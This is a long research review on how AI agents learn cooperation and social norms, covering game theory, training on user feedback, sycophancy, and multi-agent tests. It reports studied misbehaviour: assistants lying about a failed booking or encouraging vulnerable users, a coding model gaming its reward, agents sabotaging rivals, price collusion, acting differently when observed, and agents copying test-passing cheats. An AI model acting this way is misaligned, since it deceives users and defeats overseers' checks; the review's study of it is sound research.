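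Agents in these studies cooperate because of pressure, similarity or a common interest. None of these requires an agent to care about its partner, and each can be absent. The table shows what agents would do in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where w is again the weight an agent gives to its partner's payoff.

| Co-player | Selfish agent that responds to pressure | Selfish agent that reasons from similarity | Agent with w above 2/3 |
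|---|---|---|---|
| Plays many rounds and retaliates | Cooperates | Cooperates if it also plans ahead | Cooperates |
| Near-copy, met once (q = 0.9) | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Stranger, met once (q = 0.5) | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Cooperates whatever happens | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

Weis and colleagues report behaviour that fits the bottom row. Partway through training, their agents mostly defected once they had identified an opponent whose strategy was unlike tit-for-tat. In their game, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so an agent with w above 1/2 would cooperate with every opponent. These agents instead cooperated with partners that could punish defection and defected against many of the others.

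Similarity and concern can partly replace each other. If an agent expects a match with probability q and gives weight w to the other's payoff, it should cooperate in a single round when

w > (5 − 7q) / (5 − 3q)

When an agent faces a stranger who is equally likely to cooperate or defect whatever the agent does, q is 0.5 and the agent cooperates only if w is above 0.43. If q is 0.6, a w above 0.25 is enough. Once q passes 5/7, even a selfish agent cooperates. Two copies of a system are likely to make the same choice, so a builder learns very little about w from seeing them cooperate.

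People may often fall into the lower rows. For example, a customer who argues once with a company's AI agent about a refund has little power over the agent, may never deal with it again, and doesn't reach decisions the way it does. None of the experiments by Ríos, Weis or their colleagues included a human player, so they offer no direct evidence about how such agents would treat people.

People are less helpless as a group. Customers can complain, courts can impose penalties, and the company can retrain or switch off its agent. Through these institutions, an agent's conduct in a single meeting can have consequences later, and people rely on them when dealing with each other too. But they work only against conduct that somebody can detect and punish, and they would weaken if AI systems became much harder to supervise.

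It's harder to say how far similarity extends to people. A language model has learned from human text, so its choices may well resemble a person's. But if a person and a model both cooperate 90% of the time out of habit, their moves will usually match even though neither choice is evidence about the other. To estimate q, researchers would have to find out whether the person's choice still matches when the model is inclined to defect.

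AI systems are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble us. Many agents run on the same few models, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that awareness of this could help them coordinate with little communication. That would be useful for a team of delivery robots, but it would be a problem if a company used one copy of a model to check another copy's work, since the checker might go easy on the other copy, expecting the same in return. The customer with the refund does not share this similarity with the agent, so fair treatment would depend on outside pressure or on a positive w. Neither Weis and colleagues' training nor the theory behind it helps produce a positive w.

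## Training with people in the loop

So far, people have mostly either supplied training text or tested agents that had finished learning, as in the human trial of Cross-Environment Cooperation. The third route that Pezzulo and colleagues propose would make people partners while the system is still learning.

*How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) gives an example of what a live partner can add. A woman at a crowded conference sees a colleague arrive, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. The colleague smiles and holds up her conference pack to show that she has already registered. Neither gesture has a fixed meaning. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, pointing to the badge might come across as an officious order to go and register.

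Within seconds, the first woman has learned that she guessed wrong, and the two have settled what a raised conference pack means. If the colleague had seen the gesture and ignored it, she would have seemed rude, and the first woman might have let her know. Recorded text can't correct a learner's own mistakes in this way, and another AI system could enforce human norms only if it already knew them.

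How much a machine can learn from people depends on how they interact with it. A rating, such as a thumbs-down, shows that something was wrong with an answer but not what. In a conversation, the person may explain the problem. When a person and a machine work together, for example on a document, the person's actions also show whether they understood the machine, and each can adapt to the other.

### Asking strangers about their photographs

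*Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early field study. Its agent learned to recognise things in pictures by asking questions in comments on people's Instagram photographs, such as what kind of flowers were in a vase. Software extracted the answers from the replies and used them to train the agent's vision model.

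The agent needed questions that would teach it something and that strangers would bother to answer. Its reward combined the two:

R = α × R(interaction) + (1 − α) × R(knowledge)

R(interaction) is a prediction, based on earlier replies, of whether people will answer. R(knowledge) is the vision model's uncertainty about the answer, and α sets the balance. Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent is choosing between three questions:

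| Question | Predicted chance of an answer | Uncertainty | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What time of day is it? | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Are these tools for left-handed people? | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| What are the lamp posts made of? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

An agent with only the interaction reward would ask about the time of day, while one with only the knowledge reward would ask about the tools and probably get no reply.

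Krishna and colleagues compared an agent given both a knowledge reward and an interaction reward with agents given only one of them. Over eight months, the agent with both rewards asked 236,000 questions. The share that people answered informatively rose from 22% to 33%, and its vision model's accuracy on social media pictures reached 39.4%. The agent with only the knowledge reward asked more questions but got 30,000 answers, compared with 70,000 for the agent with both, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. The agent with only the interaction reward got the most replies per question, but it kept asking about colours and times of day, so its vision model hardly improved.

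The successful agent chose from a limited range of realistic questions that it had learned before deployment. Another agent, which could compose any sentence, became incoherent, and the researchers stopped it when its response rate fell to 6%. When people edited the successful agent's questions to make them more appealing, its response rate rose only to 37%, so its own wording was already nearly as effective as the edited wording.

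Over time, the agent asked more about materials and colours and less about why people were doing things. Krishna and colleagues describe this as learning the community's prosocial norms. But the agent learns from the interaction reward only which questions get answers, and a selfish agent that wants data has as much reason to ask easy questions as a prosocial agent does. Paid crowd workers checked every question before it went online, so the agent had no chance to learn from giving serious offence, and the study doesn't show whether it would have learned to avoid it.

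### Learning from what people say next

Chatbot users refine or correct their requests far more often than they express satisfaction. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified people's messages in more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages refined or corrected an earlier request, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% were refinements or corrections.

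Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using these messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. The method also raised average accuracy on reasoning problems from 26.5% to 31.8%, although simulated users pointed out the errors in that experiment.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a correction without a rewrite. The model looks at the original answer again, this time with the person's next message in view, and the method compares the probability of each word before and after:

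A = log [ P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation) ]

Training makes words with a positive A more likely and words with a negative A less likely. In one example, a person asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and complains when the assistant answers "YES, water is wet". Suppose the model's probability of adding more words after "YES" falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when the complaint is added to its input. A is the log of the new probability divided by the old one, log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1. Training therefore discourages the extra words but can leave "YES" alone, whereas a thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer.

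After training on 14,000 real conversations, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on hard maths and coding tasks fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

The people in both sets of conversations were correcting the mistakes of older OpenAI models, so this was still passive training for the new models. The method may also teach a model to give in. If the model tends to back down when it sees someone wrongly object to a correct answer, training will make it more likely to give the wrong answer before anyone objects.

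### Practising with simulated users

Because training with real people is expensive, researchers often have a language model play the user. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate how a conversation might continue after each possible reply. It rewarded replies that led to better final results, less reading and writing for the user, and a more engaging exchange.

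They then asked 201 people to write a document with the trained assistant, the original Llama model, or the original model instructed to ask questions. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original model. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it directly answered only 72% of clear questions, down from 90%.

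Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found that the choice of simulated user can determine whether training helps. They trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained one in 58% of comparisons and to the first in 57%.

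The role-playing model was too predictable and cooperative, so the assistant trained with it had learned to work with an unusually easy partner. Using a larger role-playing model didn't help, but using a larger model fitted to real users did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 real people and finds that the simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback.

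Role-playing users can still be useful. Wu and colleagues also used one, but it worked towards a known goal, such as an existing article, and the reward measured how close the result came to that goal. Suh and colleagues trained on open-ended conversations scored by other language models, where a simulated user's unrealistic habits may matter more. *UserRL* (2025), which provides eight practice environments with simulated users, reports that its gains carried over to real people in some evaluations.

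### Learning on the job

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its models directly on customers' behaviour. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. The cycle turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and checks the new version against a set of tests. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An earlier Cursor model for completing code learned when not to make a suggestion. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

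The coding model also found ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor at first discarded training examples with broken commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. To an observer, these questions look like the consultative behaviour that Wu and colleagues trained for. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

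People also adapt during joint activity, which makes it hard to tell whether the person or the agent has learned. *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) describes an agent that learns from an operator's decisions during two-minute rounds and guides the operator with highlights and help with aiming. Performance improved from round to round, but the paper attributes this to the operators learning to trust the cues earlier.

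The case for robots learning with people still rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, propose "baby" robots that start with minimal abilities and learn through physical work and planning with human companions. They expect mutual understanding to require similarly organised minds and first-hand experience. Their paper includes no experiment, and they think that both this approach and its main alternative, robots built on large pretrained models, are decades from practical use.

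### A school for social skills

*The SocialAI school* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a syllabus for AI agents based on child development. Following Tomasello, it starts with skills that appear before and around nine months of age, such as working out what someone else can see, sharing attention and understanding pointing. It also uses the psychologist Jerome Bruner's idea of scaffolding, in which an adult does the parts of a task that are too hard for the child and gradually hands them over.

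The school is a program that generates small grid worlds in which an agent has to find an apple with the help of a scripted partner. In one exercise, the apple is in one of two boxes. Once the agent makes eye contact, the partner points to the correct box, and the agent has to open that one because a wrong choice locks both.

To test whether an agent understands pointing, Kovač and colleagues train it with a partner who points to boxes, levers and three other kinds of object. The agent also practises alone with a single door, so it learns how doors work. In the test, the partner points to a door for the first time, and the agent must choose between two. Guessing would succeed half the time, so only a higher score would suggest that the agent had learned what pointing means.

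With the syllabus, researchers can identify which skill an agent lacks, which is hard to tell from an ordinary conversation. But the scripted partner can't negotiate a new meaning or take offence, so an agent prepared in the school still needs to train with people.

### Acting on an agreement nobody made

Chater proposes virtual bargaining for situations the script doesn't cover. Each agent works out what the two would agree to if they could discuss the matter, then does its part without discussion.

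He illustrates this with a two-player game involving three boxes, some of which hide bananas and the rest scorpions. One player sees what is inside and has a single token to place on a box. The other then chooses which boxes to open. Both gain from bananas and lose heavily from scorpions.

If both players know that there is one banana, the first player puts the token on the banana. If both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, the first player usually puts the token on the scorpion, and the second opens the other two boxes. The token's meaning has reversed, although the players are strangers and have agreed on nothing. They would have agreed to mark the scorpion if they had discussed it, because marking a banana safely yields only one banana, while marking the scorpion yields two. If both know that the second player can open only one box, marking the scorpion no longer has an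 advantage, and the first player usually marks a banana again.

The courteous robots that kept colliding at the doorway could use the same reasoning. If both can see which is closer to the door, each might conclude that they would have agreed to let the closer one go first. Working out what they would have agreed to is harder when their interests conflict or when each knows something the other doesn't. Chater accepts that simulating how people reach agreements in general may be as difficult as understanding human intelligence.

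Virtual bargaining explains how agents understand each other, and it doesn't require goodwill. Chater points out that two enemies could both know what the token is supposed to mean and still expect it to be a lie.

### When approval is the reward

Companies can collect users' approval for free, which makes it a tempting reward. To test the effects of using it this way, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users.

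In one scenario, the assistant tries to book a ticket and gets an error message that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users said they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rewarded the assistant for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

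This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. Suppose it raises a vulnerable user's average rating from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers everyone else's from 0.9 to 0.2. Encouraging everybody would lower the overall average by 0.67, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.014. That gain is small, but other users' ratings don't fall, so training favours an assistant that can tell the two groups apart. In the experiment, the assistant did this from details of the users' character, even when those details didn't describe anyone as gullible.

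The assistant became better at predicting people, but nothing in its reward gave it a positive w. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An assistant's stated concern for people is therefore weak evidence that it cares about them.

Averages can hide this behaviour. If an assistant misbehaves with only 2% of users, a random check of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of those users. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, often showed little change after training, and showed no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

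The users in these experiments were simulated, but a milder version of the problem has occurred in a widely used product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. According to The Decoder, the usual evaluations and small user tests did not detect the problem, although some experts had raised concerns about how the model communicated. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

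Sycophancy also has other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked sycophancy in three open models through training, using three benchmarks. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These models did not learn from the approval of their own users, so the results don't conflict with Williams and colleagues' findings. They do mean that leaving out ratings isn't enough to remove sycophancy.

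Where people do prefer flattery, training can exaggerate the preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of preference training, in which

odds after training = odds before × exp(Δ / β)

Here Δ is the extra reward for a flattering answer, and β sets how closely the model has to stick to its earlier behaviour. If a model flatters half the time before training, and Δ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, training raises the odds of flattery to about 7.4 to 1, so the model flatters 88% of the time.

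### What the remedies achieved

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples during training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often worked better. But in the booking scenario, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged the user from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

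Another remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with the user. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the extra reward and return flattery to 50%. However, the penalty could discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* examines such a penalty only in theory and leaves open whether it would reduce other benefits of preference training.

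*RLHS* (2025) instead has evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Models trained this way produced less immediate satisfaction than models trained on instant ratings, but served users' interests better and left them with fewer regrets. This should help with a false booking, which the traveller will discover at the airport, but would help less when the user never finds out that the advice was bad.

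Reading transcripts is not enough to measure harm to real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change, since manipulative tactics can fail.

### Who takes part, and whose norms count

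People are slow and expensive training partners. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation, which lasted 28 minutes on average. At that rate, 14,000 conversations would cost $140,000 and take about 6,600 hours. The Overcooked agents trained for 3 billion steps. Krishna and colleagues' agent would need about 8,500 years to ask that many questions, although an agent usually learns more from a person's answer than from one step in the game.

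Companies with many customers can train much faster, but they also expose more people to mistakes. The people in the study by Krishna and colleagues had not agreed to take part beforehand. The researchers had each question checked, and 48 hours later sent people a message that explained the study and offered to leave out their answers. Williams and colleagues did not involve real users, partly because deliberately exposing people to manipulation could be unethical. Retraining a product every few hours leaves little time to notice harm that develops slowly, and OpenAI's experience shows that routine tests may not catch it.

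What the system learns also depends on who takes part. Krishna and colleagues' agent learned from Instagram users who chose to reply, and about two-thirds of its questions got no useful answer even at the end. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 users, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers that a beginner could follow. A single model trained to please the average user would probably serve the larger group. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

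Adapting to each person would help with differences in style, but it relies on the same ability to tell users apart that Williams and colleagues' assistant used to find vulnerable ones. It also leaves out anyone who isn't in the conversation. If a landlord asks for help misleading a tenant, the system may get strong approval from the landlord and no feedback from the tenant. A builder who wants the system to respect the tenant needs a source for that norm other than the landlord's approval.

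## Testing whether the result is social, prosocial and durable

If only the landlord rates the assistant, a system that misleads the tenant can score very well. Every test of a trained system has some gap like this, so a tester needs several tests. A sensible order starts with whether the system predicts other agents at all and ends with whether its good conduct lasts.

### Predicting others

A system with a social world model should predict other agents better than one that ignores them. Testing this requires scoring each prediction separately, because average predictions can hide the difference. At the doorway, the individualistic and social models both predicted that the way would be clear in 70% of encounters, and it was, but their predictions for individual encounters differed. One scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the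 other robot goes and 0 if it waits. After one observed move, the average squared error for the next move is 0.21 for the individualistic model and 0.14 for the social one.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar comparison for language models. A listener chooses between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener. Because the reports overlap, the lies eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. The researchers compared each model with a simple rule that accepts every report and with one that drops the liar once the contradictions identify it. If the first rule is right 60% of the time and the second 90%, a model that is right 75% of the time has closed half the gap.

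Newer Claude models closed more of the gap than older ones. When the scout lied often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Models also need to recognise when one agent is right and the others are wrong. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%.

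A good score shows that a system keeps track of who is reliable, but a swindler would score well too.

### Cooperating with strangers in unfamiliar settings

The Overcooked experiments tested agents with new partners in new kitchens, but everyone shared one reward. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which the agents' interests partly conflicted. Its five text-based settings included merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

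Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams could compete only on the code around it. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. In some scenarios, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which tested whether cooperation survives a few selfish newcomers. In others, the submitted agent joined a group of agents with their own habits, which tested whether it could pick up local customs.

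The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline agent that simply tried to act rationally. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion, and the worst agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Several teams said that their agents had done much better in practice runs, which suggests that they had tuned them to the public scenarios.

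Models much stronger than Gemma 2, which is now old, still fail in unfamiliar settings. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on two games with hidden rules. In OpenCleanup, a version of the earlier river-cleaning game, agents have to discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and more than 57 million sets of rules are possible. In OpenHarvest, an eaten apple grows back only while others remain nearby. Five copies of a model played five trials under the same rules. They couldn't talk to each other, but each could keep notes from one trial to the next.

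Most models learned some of the rules and scored higher in the second trial than in the first. But the work of cleaning the river fell to fewer and fewer agents. Guo and colleagues measured this with

effective number of cleaners = 1 / Σ s²

where s is each agent's share of the cleaning. If all five clean equally, the result is 5. If one agent does 80% of the work and the others 5% each, it is about 1.5. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." It had predicted the others correctly and used the prediction to avoid doing its share.

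No team kept the orchard alive for a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest because it worked out that it should wait for apples to regrow, but from the third trial on, almost all of its copies stopped waiting. One concluded that it should eat the good apples "before rivals do", while its rivals, which were copies of the same model, were drawing the same conclusion.

Guo and colleagues then put five different models in one game. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noticing that others had stopped. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained most. A selfish agent might also have kept cleaning, even though this looks generous. If an agent collects 20 apples while cleaning and would collect only 5 if the river were polluted, it is better off cleaning even when the others do nothing. In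 OpenHarvest, where holding back mostly benefited the others, Claude stopped holding back. Each model played under only three sets of rules, so small differences between models mean little.

A tester who used only a simpler game could miss the decline that appeared in OpenCleanup. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used a game in which players pay into a common pot. People usually pay in less as the game goes on, but seven of the eleven models ended up paying in more than at the start, three paid in the same amount, and one paid in less.

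Agents may also receive instructions that conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about each other. All the models it tested began to sabotage their rivals, for example by locking accounts or running scripts that shut down competing programs. For two older models, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But copies of the strongest models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce.

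All these tests reward agents for finding mutual gains. In the Concordia scenarios, an agent could by design reach its own goal only through such gains, so a perfectly selfish agent could win the contest.

### Helping when nothing comes back

To look for a positive w, the tester has to remove the selfish reasons to help. If helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises the other's by b, an agent that cares about nothing else should help when

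w > c / b

The tester can vary the agent's sacrifice (c) and the partner's gain (b) to find the point at which the agent stops helping, then repeat the test with partners who can repay, punish or observe the agent and with partners who can't. If the agent helps 80% of the time when partners can do these things and 30% when they can't, most of its helpfulness was strategic. Even the remaining 30% might come from habit or obedience.

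The usual test of prosociality is the Dictator Game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) calls the game a pure measure of prosociality because the recipient cannot respond. But the paper also describes a theory that people share because breaking the norm of an equal split makes them uncomfortable.

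The two motives predict different behaviour. Each dollar given away lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and adds w to its utility, so an agent with a fixed w below 1 should give nothing. If the amount triples on the way, as in the trust game, the agent should give everything once w is above 1/3. An agent that follows the norm of an equal split would give about half when the amount doesn't triple. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two prompts for this game that differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. If that word alone changed how much a model gave, the model would seem to be playing a role rather than applying a fixed w. A tester could also change how much each dollar is worth to the recipient, which should matter to an agent with a fixed w but not to one that always gives half.

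*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models cooperate more when they are observed. Small open models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with strangers. Some were told that future opponents would see their choice, and others that it was anonymous. Models trained to reason at length cooperated 11.6 percentage points more often when their choice was public, compared with 3.9 points for ordinary chat models. In private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a stranger with a perfect reputation than against one with a slightly worse record, perhaps because a trustworthy partner is safer to exploit.

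Observation also affects what agents say. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), debating agents often moved publicly towards the position of someone who mattered to their career or funding. Off the record, they sometimes gave that pressure as the reason.

However, the researchers read every answer even when they tell the model that nobody is watching, and a capable model may suspect this. A better test would also examine ordinary use, where the model has less reason to think it is being tested.

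Some recent models help when they have little to gain. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five models in seven realistic work situations. In one, an agent has filled a shared computing queue with its own jobs, and a newcomer can't run anything unless the agent gives up some of its places. Across all seven situations, Claude Opus 4.8 acted as if it cared about the other agent in 38% of cases, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models. Some of this behavior was only kind words. Claude offered more comfort than practical help, while GPT-5.5 did the reverse.

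Whether Claude helped also depended on how much other work it would leave undone and how much the other agent needed help. When monitoring conversations, it always stepped in to stop one agent abusing another if this left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose. This result covers three of the six conversations; in the other three, the number made no difference. Claude was also much more likely to abandon its own task to help a peer that expressed great distress. Either real concern or a learned dislike of distressed language would produce this pattern, and Cassel and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish the two.

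Researchers can better understand why a system helps others if they can inspect its internals. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) extends Yoshida and Man's question about hungry partners, using an agent simple enough to inspect. The agent did not help when it only had access to its partner's state, but it did when that state was linked to its own regulation. Experiments disabling parts of the agent supported the same conclusion. It is much harder to know which part to disable in a large language model.

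### Outsiders and the agent's own group

Two sellers who agree to raise their prices are cooperating. If each gains 2 and their customers lose 6, a test that counts only the sellers' payoffs records a gain of 4, although sellers and customers together lose 2. *CoopEval* warns about this kind of collusion, and Anthropic observed it among three to eight Claude sellers that each tried to maximise profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board when they had no channel.

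An agent that cares about others should turn down an advantage that harms those outside its alliance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret message channel or secret hints to share with one partner, and described the offer as unfair to the other players. Ten models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to any of the eight open models, including one that refused.

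The two models that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same tools when the offer didn't mention unfairness. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Claude had also turned down tools that were openly available to every player, so concern for the others is unlikely to explain its earlier refusals. A tester should therefore describe an offer in several ways and check whether the agent can work out for itself who would lose.

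Agents may also treat some outsiders better than others. In one of Cassel and colleagues' settings, Claude Opus 4.8 shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with a Claude agent labelled as GPT-5.5. Its choice depended on the label rather than the underlying model, but it usually cited efficiency or its own task as the reason, without mentioning the label. If a lender's agent behaved like this, customers would get better or worse terms depending on which company's agent they had sent.

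Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect of labels. After ten exchanges in which the other player had returned the money fairly, models trained on descriptions of exploitative users sent $7.30 when that player was described only as a person, but $3.70 when the player was described as a user of AI assistants.

Such loyalties may come from an agent's past interactions. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, divided eight agents into two groups with meaningless names. The agents shared points for ten rounds, and then each divided another ten points among a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. When agents had no shared history, the group name typically led an agent to give its own side about 2 points more. In 11 of 15 OpenAI models, the ten rounds of history added another 3.5 to 8 points, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same group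 name.

Chen then gave the agents a scripted history instead of letting them produce one through play. Agents that had seen their group treat both sides equally showed almost no favouritism. Those that had seen their group favour the other side also favoured the other side. GPT-6 Astra had divided points evenly after real play, but it took sides after a scripted history in which each group favoured its own members. An even split in one test may therefore reflect a peaceful history more than a fair disposition.

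For people, the important division is between humans and AI systems. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents favoured their own group over another group of agents, but that this bias disappeared when they were told the others were human. It could return when agents doubted this. The agents gave up nothing themselves, and Chen found that group names have much larger effects when generosity requires no sacrifice. A version in which agents could keep the points would better show how they treat people when being generous means giving something up.

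### Bad company

Chen's agents learned from their groups whom to favour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents also learn from each other to cheat. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each session in which a model submitted work as one agent. Before each experiment, Vaid registered the design, sample size, main outcome and expected range of results, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

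The agents had to solve programming problems that came with a faulty test, which any correct program would fail. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing the expected answer into its code.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' work, in which software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

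Agents copied the cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, but many still copied it. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

Agents probably cheated both because they took acceptance as permission and because they learned from the record how to cheat, which they might not have worked out alone. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code which passes the tests is accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no example to copy. Showing lone agents an anonymous piece of working code raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

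Cheating also carried over to new tasks, but not always. In a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed one cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on the next problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

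Interaction can therefore pass on bad habits as well as good ones, though good conduct spread less reliably. When a team's record contained a cheat that was not marked as accepted, an honest agent's warning reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. When the cheat was marked as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Copying is therefore not inevitable, although Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Agents have also copied cheats outside such controlled tests. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grading system. The trick spread through their shared library, and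 within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

### Further training

Vaid's agents had fixed weights, so their behaviour changed only because of what was in their context. It is still unknown whether accepted cheats would do lasting damage if they entered a model's training data. Earlier experiments give reason to worry, since 164 examples were enough to override a fictional charter, and ordinary self-interested rewards removed language models' initial willingness to cooperate.

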